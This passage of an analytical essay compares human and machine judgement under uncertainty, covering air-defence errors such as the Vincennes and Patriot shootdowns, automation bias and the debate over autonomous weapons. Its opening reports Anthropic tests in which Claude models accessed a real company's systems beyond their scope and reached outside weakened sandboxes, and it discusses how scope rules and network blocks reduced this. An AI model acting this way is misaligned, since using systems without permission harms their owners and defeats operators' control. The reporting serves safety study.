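Checking whether a server was on a list of permitted systems would have been easier for the models than judging from certificates, dates and response times whether it was real. With such a list, a model could leave other people's computers alone even if it believed the whole internet was a replica. The list would need exact addresses, however, because a company name misled Opus 4.7.

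Anthropic thinks it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept the models off the internet altogether. The replays of Opus 4.7's run, in which Anthropic changed one thing at a time, give this some support:

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
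| A banner on the system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Telling the model that it had no permission made a large difference, while giving it more proof that the company was real made almost none, because it had already identified the company as real.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the start might have had much less effect by the end. But these replays began when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a rule given at the beginning might prevent such a plan from forming.

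A later Anthropic test, Siren, gives better evidence on that. It sets routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell to about 2% or less. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cautions that these rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use. The tasks also weren't hacking exercises, in which a model is told to break into systems.

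Even 2% is a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times. BTW Media says the common fault was in the test environment, where no independent system checked whether the model had permission to contact a destination. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, takes a similar view in Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and wants organisations to decide what authority an agent has and which actions need approval. A network that blocks every address outside the exercise does so whether or not the model treats the address as real.

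## Air-defence errors by people and by machines, 1988 and 2003

Nobody tested people in the position of Anthropic's models, but air-defence crews face a similar problem with lives at stake. They have a few minutes to identify an approaching object from a symbol on a screen, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their mistakes almost second by second.

In 1988 an American warship's computer correctly recorded that an aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew believed it was diving towards them. In 2003 computers mislabelled two friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews accepted the labels. Both cases test the third premise of the contextual-judgement argument, that people can make the distinctions a situation requires.

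### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers and missiles. Aegis could track an aircraft but not identify its type, so that decision was up to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's tapes with what crew members remembered. The memories in this table come from four of them:

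| Distance from the ship, nautical miles | Altitude on the tapes, feet | Altitude a crew member remembered, feet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (the first missile hits) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, but the crew remembered it diving. Their memories could have become distorted after the event, but the officers and sailors also testified that one man was calling out a falling altitude over the ship's internal circuit before the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. Rogers' adviser on air threats passed this on as fact without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later explained that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable.

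The first error came when a sailor identified the Airbus as an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ship or ground station sends a radio signal and the aircraft replies with a code. The Airbus sent a civilian code throughout, but the sailor's IFF equipment didn't automatically follow the aircraft he selected on his screen. For almost 90 seconds after he selected the Airbus, the equipment stayed set to the area around the airport. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, which the weather that day made possible.

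Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew then fell into "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously reject or distort whatever doesn't fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought the man calling out the altitude might have confused it with the distance, which really was falling. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was actually the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

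*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), gives an explanation that the inquiry doesn't. Aegis first gave the Airbus the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number another ship was using. It reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the Airbus, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

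The inquiry ruled out one kind of confusion, in which two aircraft share a track number on the data link between ships. But its timeline lists track number 4474, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, as an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the shootdown gave the Airbus's speed as 445 knots, although it was flying at about 385. Cox's explanation can therefore account for both the wrong speed and the imaginary dive, while misreading the distance can't account for both. The number 4474 had changed meaning while looking the same, like the "yes" from the refund shop's parcel lockers. Scenario fulfilment could still explain why nobody questioned the answer.

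### Context that misled the captain

Rogers took context into account. He knew that intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and that Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The aircraft was heading for his ship and not answering warnings. It was also three or four miles from the centre of its air route, and he had seen airliners keep to the centre.

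All of this had an innocent explanation. The air route was 20 miles wide. The pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. According to Cox, a sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because it had left 27 minutes late and partly because of a time-zone difference.

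Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Anyone who learned from those challenges would expect the next aircraft challenged to be military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in a single week that July, so the challenges were a poor sample of air traffic there, much as one hospital's X-rays are a poor sample of all X-rays.

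Some people did judge correctly. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. About 18 miles away, on the frigate USS Sides, Commander David Carlson had a less advanced radar but concluded that the aircraft was no threat. He could see it climbing, and it did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it, as a fighter normally would. Carlson did not share his conclusion because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

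Carlson had an easier task, since he wasn't in a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at him. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing of a possible threat. During that time one of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The displays also made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens couldn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier numbers.

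Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was diving had mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had decided the outcome. If Crowe was right, accurate data alone might not have saved the Airbus. A fully automatic system might not have done better either, because a program set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have fired.

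### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer in the Patriot system, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, misidentified friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

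The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first error happened. Patriot classified objects by how they flew and by other features, including whether they answered an IFF signal. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. The classification rules were very broad, covering the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq's weapons.

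Both kinds of IFF that could have protected the Tornado failed. The aircraft didn't answer the encrypted signal, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The coalition's aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The program counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, although a broken device or a missing code could also explain it.

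The operators had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. In principle they could have asked their battalion headquarters, but only through a radio link with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thinks that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were watching up to 50 objects, and had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

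The Patriot operators had little independent evidence to judge by. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displayed the computer's conclusions as icons. An operator who knew the prescribed speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base might have doubted those conclusions, because the Tornado was following the published procedure. But the people who wrote that procedure hadn't allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

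The US Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic operation for heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending, and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot was not supposed to defend against aircraft in this war. The board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

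These proportions greatly affect how far a crew should trust a label. Suppose that Patriot recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented error rate).

| | Heavy attack (invented) | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 500 | 41,000 |
| Expected false "missile" labels | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| Share of "missile" labels that are false | about 0.01% | about 31% |

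An operator who fires at everything the program labels a missile is almost always right in the heavy attack but wrong nearly a third of the time in Iraq, even though the program is equally accurate in both. The real risk per flight is harder to work out because several batteries might observe the same aircraft.

The Defense Science Board still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. Hawley (2007) considers both the nine successes and the two mistakes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of the human side of the system. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

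In a third incident, described in a US Army statement, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. People were therefore making the same sort of error in the same war.

### Ironies of automation

Armies keep a person in charge of such systems partly to catch the computer's mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but much of her argument applies to Patriot.

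Designers automate a job because they consider people slow or unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. But someone who seldom does a job by hand gets worse at it. People's attention also falls off within about half an hour when they watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. The Uber employee who was supposed to supervise the test car in Tempe was in that position. If a computer makes a decision because it is faster than a person, the person has no time to check the decision.

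In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied. Hawley writes that the crews' job had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, while training and staff selection stayed much the same. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

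The crews had also learned to trust the display. Patriot's culture, in a phrase Hawley quotes, emphasised "trusting the system without question." Yet Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. The developers didn't fully correct the fault, and the crews' training didn't cover it, so operators who hadn't heard of it elsewhere had no particular reason to look for it.

After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them with confusing situations and surprises. The training seems at least as important. More control would not have helped on the Vincennes, where people already made the decision. Rogers would have done better to rely more on his computer, and the Patriot crews less on theirs. A crew has to know how its own system tends to fail to judge how much to rely on it.

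A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* supports Bainbridge's point about practice. It covered four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed, so the fall may not all be due to lost skill.

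### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well people and simple formulas make predictions, and gave an example in which a person should obviously do better. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so no sensible person would stick to its prediction.

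The broken-leg example illustrates the argument for contextual judgement, yet Meehl concluded that people should seldom overrule a formula, because they see exceptions too often. A person can spot every real exception and still do worse than the formula, as an invented example shows. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. Five involve a real exception, and it gets all of those wrong. It gets 80% of the other 95 right, for a total of 76. A person who reverses the five wrong predictions gains five correct answers. But if the same person also reverses 20 ordinary predictions, of which 16 were right, the total drops to 69. At that rate, the person does better than the formula only with eight or fewer needless reversals.

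*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues, compared clinicians' judgement with formulas and other fixed procedures. The studies covered medical and psychological predictions, such as diagnoses and whether a patient would recover. The formulas and other procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, they were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6 to 16%. Often the two were about equally accurate. The average difference remained when the clinicians were more experienced.

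Clinicians clearly outperformed the formula in only a few studies, and in most of those they had information that the formula lacked, as Meehl's example would predict. But the studies can't show how people cope with unforeseen events, because the researchers chose questions that came up often enough to build and test a formula. A product recall or a police roadblock would hardly affect such a comparison, just as miles driven in unusual conditions hardly affect a robotaxi company's crash rate.

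### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors in people's judgement, and Gary Klein for studies of firefighters and other experts who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about whether to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the expert must have had plenty of practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

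Chess players and experienced firefighters largely meet the conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. Because both groups may feel equally confident, Kahneman and Klein warned against taking confidence as a sign that an intuition is sound.

Air-defence crews meet the second condition poorly. The Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. Its crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic in at least one exercise, but real encounters give poor feedback, because if an aircraft turns away after a warning, nobody on the ship finds out whether it would have attacked. The Patriot crews had practised a great deal, but on general threats, with little training in recognising false alarms. Such practice can make people quicker and more confident without making them better at telling a Tornado from a missile.

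This is a problem for the third premise of the contextual-judgement argument, because people can't have practised or had feedback on situations that nobody foresaw. If good intuition depends on practice, it should be least reliable in those situations, where the argument depends on it most.

But a situation that is new to a program's designers may not be new to the person who meets it. People know that a professor with a leg in a cast is unlikely to go to the cinema, even if they have never met such a case. The clerk who deals with the recalled kettles may never have seen a recall, but she knows about dangerous appliances and about customers who have thrown things away, so only the combination is new to her. The crew of the Vincennes faced a stranger combination, an airliner crossing a gun battle seven minutes after take-off, and had far less time to think about it.

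People can still reason about situations they have no experience of. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. The satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. Nobody had practice in recognising the start of a nuclear war, so his judgement wasn't trained intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense. He reasoned from general knowledge about war and, unlike the Patriot crews, from knowledge of his system's weaknesses.

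He was also lucky. He later put the odds that he was right at about 50-50, and another officer might have reasoned differently from the same evidence. We can't infer from his one success, or from the one failure aboard the Vincennes, how often people get such decisions right. Investigators study the shootdowns, but a crew that correctly holds its fire may leave no public record.

### People with AI advice

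In an experiment, researchers can count successes as well as failures. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
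|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Unlike the Patriot crews, who saw mostly icons, they could see the whole X-ray and didn't have to decide within a minute. But they knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes, which may have made them less careful than usual.

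Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate the newest models and most used ordinary tasks, so they are limited evidence about situations nobody had planned for. But they suggest that a supervisor who is worse than the machine at a task can't be relied on to improve its decisions.

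Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The volunteers were not trained operators and no lives depended on their answers, but the result is consistent with the difference between Petrov and the Patriot crews. A brief introduction to a system may lead people to trust it without teaching them when they shouldn't.

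## Telling civilians from combatants: the argument over autonomous weapons

After a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. That makes it a software agent, but not necessarily a new or advanced one, since warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves for decades. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

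Much of the legal dispute over autonomous weapons is about distinction, the rule in the law of armed conflict that attackers must tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at military targets. Critics argue that machines can't do this reliably because it takes contextual judgement, and many critics want a treaty banning at least some of these weapons.

### What distinction requires

Part of the task is recognising objects. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a Texas National Security Review article that defends some autonomous weapons, Wood (2026) says that in a war between regular armies, identifying something as a tank is usually enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Uniforms make most soldiers recognisable too. But the law protects some people who look like combatants and withdraws protection from some who look like civilians.

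The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks on a combatant who is in enemy hands, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. He keeps this protection only if he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. A soldier who has lost a leg is therefore a lawful target while he is still firing, but not once he passes out.

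Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act. The person must also be acting in support of one side against another. Carrying a gun doesn't prove that someone is taking part, because in some civil wars civilians carry the same guns as the fighters. When an attacker doubts whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

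### The man on the roof

Suppose insurgents have been shelling army convoys in a town. A man in ordinary clothes stands on a roof above the main road. When a convoy comes into view, he speaks into a mobile phone for ten seconds and keeps watching it.

Suppose a video shows a man on a roof making a phone call while an army convoy is nearby. He may be giving the convoy's position to a mortar crew. If so, his call is likely to harm the army, it leads directly to the shelling, and he makes it to help the insurgents, so the law allows soldiers to attack him while he does it. Or he may be telling his daughter to stay indoors until the soldiers have gone, in which case he is a civilian. The video is the same in both cases, so a program that correctly recognised the man, the roof and the phone would still have no way to tell which call he was making.

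Other evidence could settle it, such as what he said, who answered, or whether shells had landed after his earlier calls. An army that intercepts calls may have some of this evidence. A soldier on the road usually has none of it, and what she can see is hard to interpret. If the street has emptied, the neighbours may be expecting an attack or may just be afraid of soldiers.

A machine could follow the rule about doubt as well as she could. Wood counts directing mortar fire by phone as direct participation, but describes a cautious program that would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Holding fire is a better fallback than a robotaxi's stop in the middle of a junction, though people may be harmed if the man really is directing the mortar. But the program must be able to detect its own uncertainty. If it had learned from past attacks to use a man on a roof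 as a shortcut for predicting shells a minute later, it might classify him as a participant with high confidence.

### Sharkey, Winter and the Red Cross

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, has argued since the 2000s that robots can't meet the requirement of distinction, for three reasons. Their sensors and vision software are too poor to pick out civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could code, because the Protocol defines civilians as people who are not combatants and leaves much to common sense. Even a robot with perfect sensors would lack the understanding of a situation that a soldier uses to judge whether an attack is appropriate.

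Sharkey's first reason concerns the state of engineering and has become less convincing. Wood holds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. The second reason works better against hand-written rules, like MYCIN's, than against a neural network, which needs no definition. But a network needs correctly labelled examples, and it would be very hard to collect thousands of videos of men on roofs and establish whom they were calling. The third reason applies the contextual-judgement argument to war.

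Wood lists Elliot Winter's 2020 article on whether autonomous weapons are compatible with distinction among the works that raise the problem of subtle cues, but also cites it in support of the claim about uniforms. The two citations are consistent, since recognising a uniform is easier than judging what the person wearing it is doing. Human Rights Watch gives an example of the harder task, in which a frightened mother runs towards a soldier to stop her children playing with toy guns nearby. A person would probably understand the scene, whereas software might detect someone charging and two armed figures.

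The ICRC concentrates on weapons aimed at people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The ICRC's concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and a weapon that attacks everyone in enemy uniform but can't recognize surrender comes close to doing that, whatever its commander intended.

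### Today's machines and all machines

These arguments support different conclusions. Better cameras and software could overcome Sharkey's first obstacle and might reduce the risk that worries the ICRC, so a claim that no machine could ever satisfy the principle of distinction needs another basis.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the frontier AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He was writing during a dispute with the US Department of Defense over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The admission carries some weight because a company seldom gains by calling its product unreliable, but Anthropic was also defending its contract terms. Amodei's statement applies to general models like Claude,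 and doesn't show how well much simpler systems work, such as a missile that searches only for the radar echo of a tank.

Choi and Kwon's tests give some independent support. The models they examined often kept their original answer after a new fact had reversed the right action. A white flag is a fact of that kind. But newer models have come out since, and they may not share the fault to the same degree.

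Some critics object to any machine deciding whether to use lethal force. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, thought that a human being should make that decision afresh each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make the related argument that a state with power over someone's life has a duty to consider that person's case when it arises, and that a program makes the decision too early.

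In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) replies to Heyns that a person did make the decision when determining which people and objects the weapon would attack. That is true, but the person decided before the man went up to the roof. If Heyns's objection is moral, neither accuracy tests nor accidents can settle it. If it is about getting the decision right, it comes back to the first premise of the contextual-judgement argument, and the answer depends on how well the machine handles facts that arose after its makers had finished.

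### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks critics should compare robots with human soldiers rather than with a standard of perfection. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that even imperfect robots would save civilian lives if they broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

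A robot doesn't get angry or want revenge. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait until a suspect fires first, whereas a soldier who waited might die. Arkin expected robots to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to interpret evidence to fit an existing belief, which is suspected in the Vincennes shootdown. That last advantage now looks less certain, at least for weapons that would run on language models, because Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence to fit its false belief that it was in a simulation.

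Arkin designed a component called an ethical governor, which sits between the targeting software and the trigger. It forbids firing unless the robot's orders call for a shot and no prohibition applies. In Afghanistan, an American drone once filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and US forces held their fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. When Arkin tested the governor in a simulation based on this event, it also blocked the shot.

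It could do so because somebody had entered the cemetery's location. If the mourners had gathered in an unmarked field, this rule would not have applied. The governor also depends on the software that describes the scene. If that software labels a crutch as a rifle, the governor may permit the shot even though it applies its rules correctly.

The survey therefore supports only part of Arkin's case. It measured abuse, which a robot without anger would have no motive to commit, but not how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. Arkin's proposals were fairly cautious. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow missions, and he has supported a moratorium until they can meet the standard he set.

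### Heller on the imaginary soldier

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives the world accurately, thinks rationally, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions, and reliably does what he decides to do. Decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, least of all in danger. Cognitive and social biases, negative emotions and physical limits all distort people's decisions. Heller also contends that the law requires far less understanding of other people's intentions than the critics assume. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

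The Vincennes crew's mistaken belief that the aircraft was diving is the kind of error Heller means, and the research that finds formulas at least as accurate as clinicians also supports him. His argument seriously weakens any case for human control that simply assumes people will judge correctly.

It doesn't show that machines will do better, however. That would require comparing people and machines on the same cases. Researchers could do this for robotaxis because there are millions of miles of driving and public crash reports. It is harder to do for telling civilians from combatants, because it is often unclear afterwards who the dead were, and armies rarely publish what they know. The forecast that success is "only a matter of time" may be right about recognising uniforms but wrong about judging whether the man on the roof is a combatant.

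Human bias can also enter the program through its training examples, which people choose and label. If an army's records count every adult man killed near a gun battle as a fighter, a program trained on those records will learn to treat such men as fighters. It will do so wherever the army uses it, while a prejudiced soldier can do harm only where he is.

Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", so that the main human decision comes earlier, when people judge whether a weapon can be used lawfully. He finds a different objection to autonomous weapons most persuasive, which is that democracies may go to war more readily if machines replace soldiers, because fewer soldiers will die.

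### Wood on weapons and attacks

Wood, a researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, has two main complaints about critics of autonomous weapons. The first is that they define these weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, which includes homing torpedoes, missiles that follow radar signals, and ships' defensive guns. The second is that they claim no such weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, even though most weapons in this category attack equipment and are not meant to look for people.

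Anti-missile systems target whatever they classify as a missile, and in 2003 Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Wood therefore overstates the opposite case when he writes that these systems target objects that can only be hostile.

His second complaint is that critics hold the weapons to a standard that isn't in the law. Distinction applies to attacks, and the people who launch them are responsible for it. A bomb can't tell civilians from combatants, yet armies may lawfully drop bombs on military targets. Legal responsibility also depends on the information reasonably available to people at the time. A soldier clearing a trench must not shoot a man he can see and hear is helpless. The pilot of a fast jet attacking the same trench can't see this, and the law doesn't require him to.

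Soldiers who want to surrender must likewise show it clearly, so attackers don't have to guess at their wishes. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, ships lower their flags, and aircraft waggle their wings. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise such signals, and reports that some systems already do.

People don't always use the standard signals to surrender. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, Ukraine, gestured to plead with a drone that was attacking him. The Ukrainian crew watching the video stopped the attack and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it into captivity. The case shows that a person can understand an improvised signal that a list of recognised signals might well have left out. A single case doesn't show how often crews notice such gestures, or how often they ignore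 them.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, including cleaners and secretaries, and he supposes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that a commander with only these two choices would have to use the drone, because the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

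One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, whereas the drone aims at him. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent in the legal sense and can't attack anybody. The commander makes the attack, and he directs it at the headquarters in both cases.

This argument is persuasive about the cleaner, who is more likely to survive the drone, but the killing of the soldiers is harder to justify. As the drone moves from room to room, its camera captures roughly what an infantryman would see, including men who drop their weapons or lie unconscious, yet the drone is expected to kill them all. By Wood's own reasoning, whoever has better information has stricter duties. A commander shouldn't be able to escape those duties by sending a machine that can't interpret its own camera footage.

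The example also assumes that the commander has a good estimate of how many mistakes the drone will make in that building, which he will seldom have in practice.

### Reliable in which place?

A weapon's error rate depends on the mix of situations it encounters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone never mistakes an empty-handed person for a fighter but mistakes half of all long objects for rifles. Its makers test it on 1,000 civilians in a city street, 20 of whom are carrying umbrellas or brooms. It wrongly identifies ten people as armed, an error rate of 1%. An army then uses it in a village at harvest time, where 600 of 1,000 civilians are carrying rakes, hoes or sticks. It wrongly identifies 300 people as armed, an error rate of 30%.

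With Patriot, the share of false labels could rise because there were more friendly aircraft, even if the risk to each aircraft stayed the same. In this case, the risk to each civilian has risen thirtyfold, although the software and its ability to recognise objects have not changed.

An enemy can deliberately try to fool the system, which patients monitored by a sepsis alarm don't do. Fighters who learn that a drone looks for rifles will wrap them in cloth or carry them in pieces. Others may pretend to surrender, which is illegal but has happened in many wars. As fighters adapt, a test that was accurate can become out of date within months.

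Claims that autonomous weapons are unreliable, or that they will be more reliable than soldiers, therefore mean little until somebody specifies the weapon, the place and the time. This is a bigger problem for Heller's general forecast than for Wood, who says that a system must be predictable enough for a particular mission. But Wood leaves it to the commander to know how the error rate changes between the city and the village. A soldier who mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle can shout a warning and see what the farmer does. If the drone can't do the same, the commander has to know beforehand that farmers there carry rakes it could mistake for rifles.

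### Limits on targets, places and times

A middle position is that machines discriminate poorly and should be used only where little discrimination is needed. The commander chooses the type of target, the area and the length of time so that almost anything the weapon can recognise will be a lawful target. These limits resemble the operational design domain of a driverless car, which is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in.

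| Use | What the weapon must recognise | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun against incoming missiles at sea | Speed and direction | A friendly or civilian aircraft matches the profile |
| A missile against military radar | A radio signal | A civilian radar station sends a similar signal |
| An anti-tank weapon on an evacuated front line | Sound, vibration or radar echo | A tractor or construction vehicle arrives, or the tank's crew surrenders |
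| A drone against soldiers in a trench | Uniforms and weapons | Soldiers are wounded or surrendering, or medics are among them |

The approach works best for the case in the first row, since the open sea has few civilians and an incoming missile leaves no time for a human decision. It works worst for the case in the last row, because wounded and surrendering soldiers are most likely to be where the fighting is, so limits on place and time cannot exclude them.

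The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but if the soldiers get off and the passengers get back on before the weapon strikes, the weapon will hit a civilian bus. The bus looks the same even though its legal meaning has changed, like the "yes" in the refund shop's records. The restriction would remove most of this problem.

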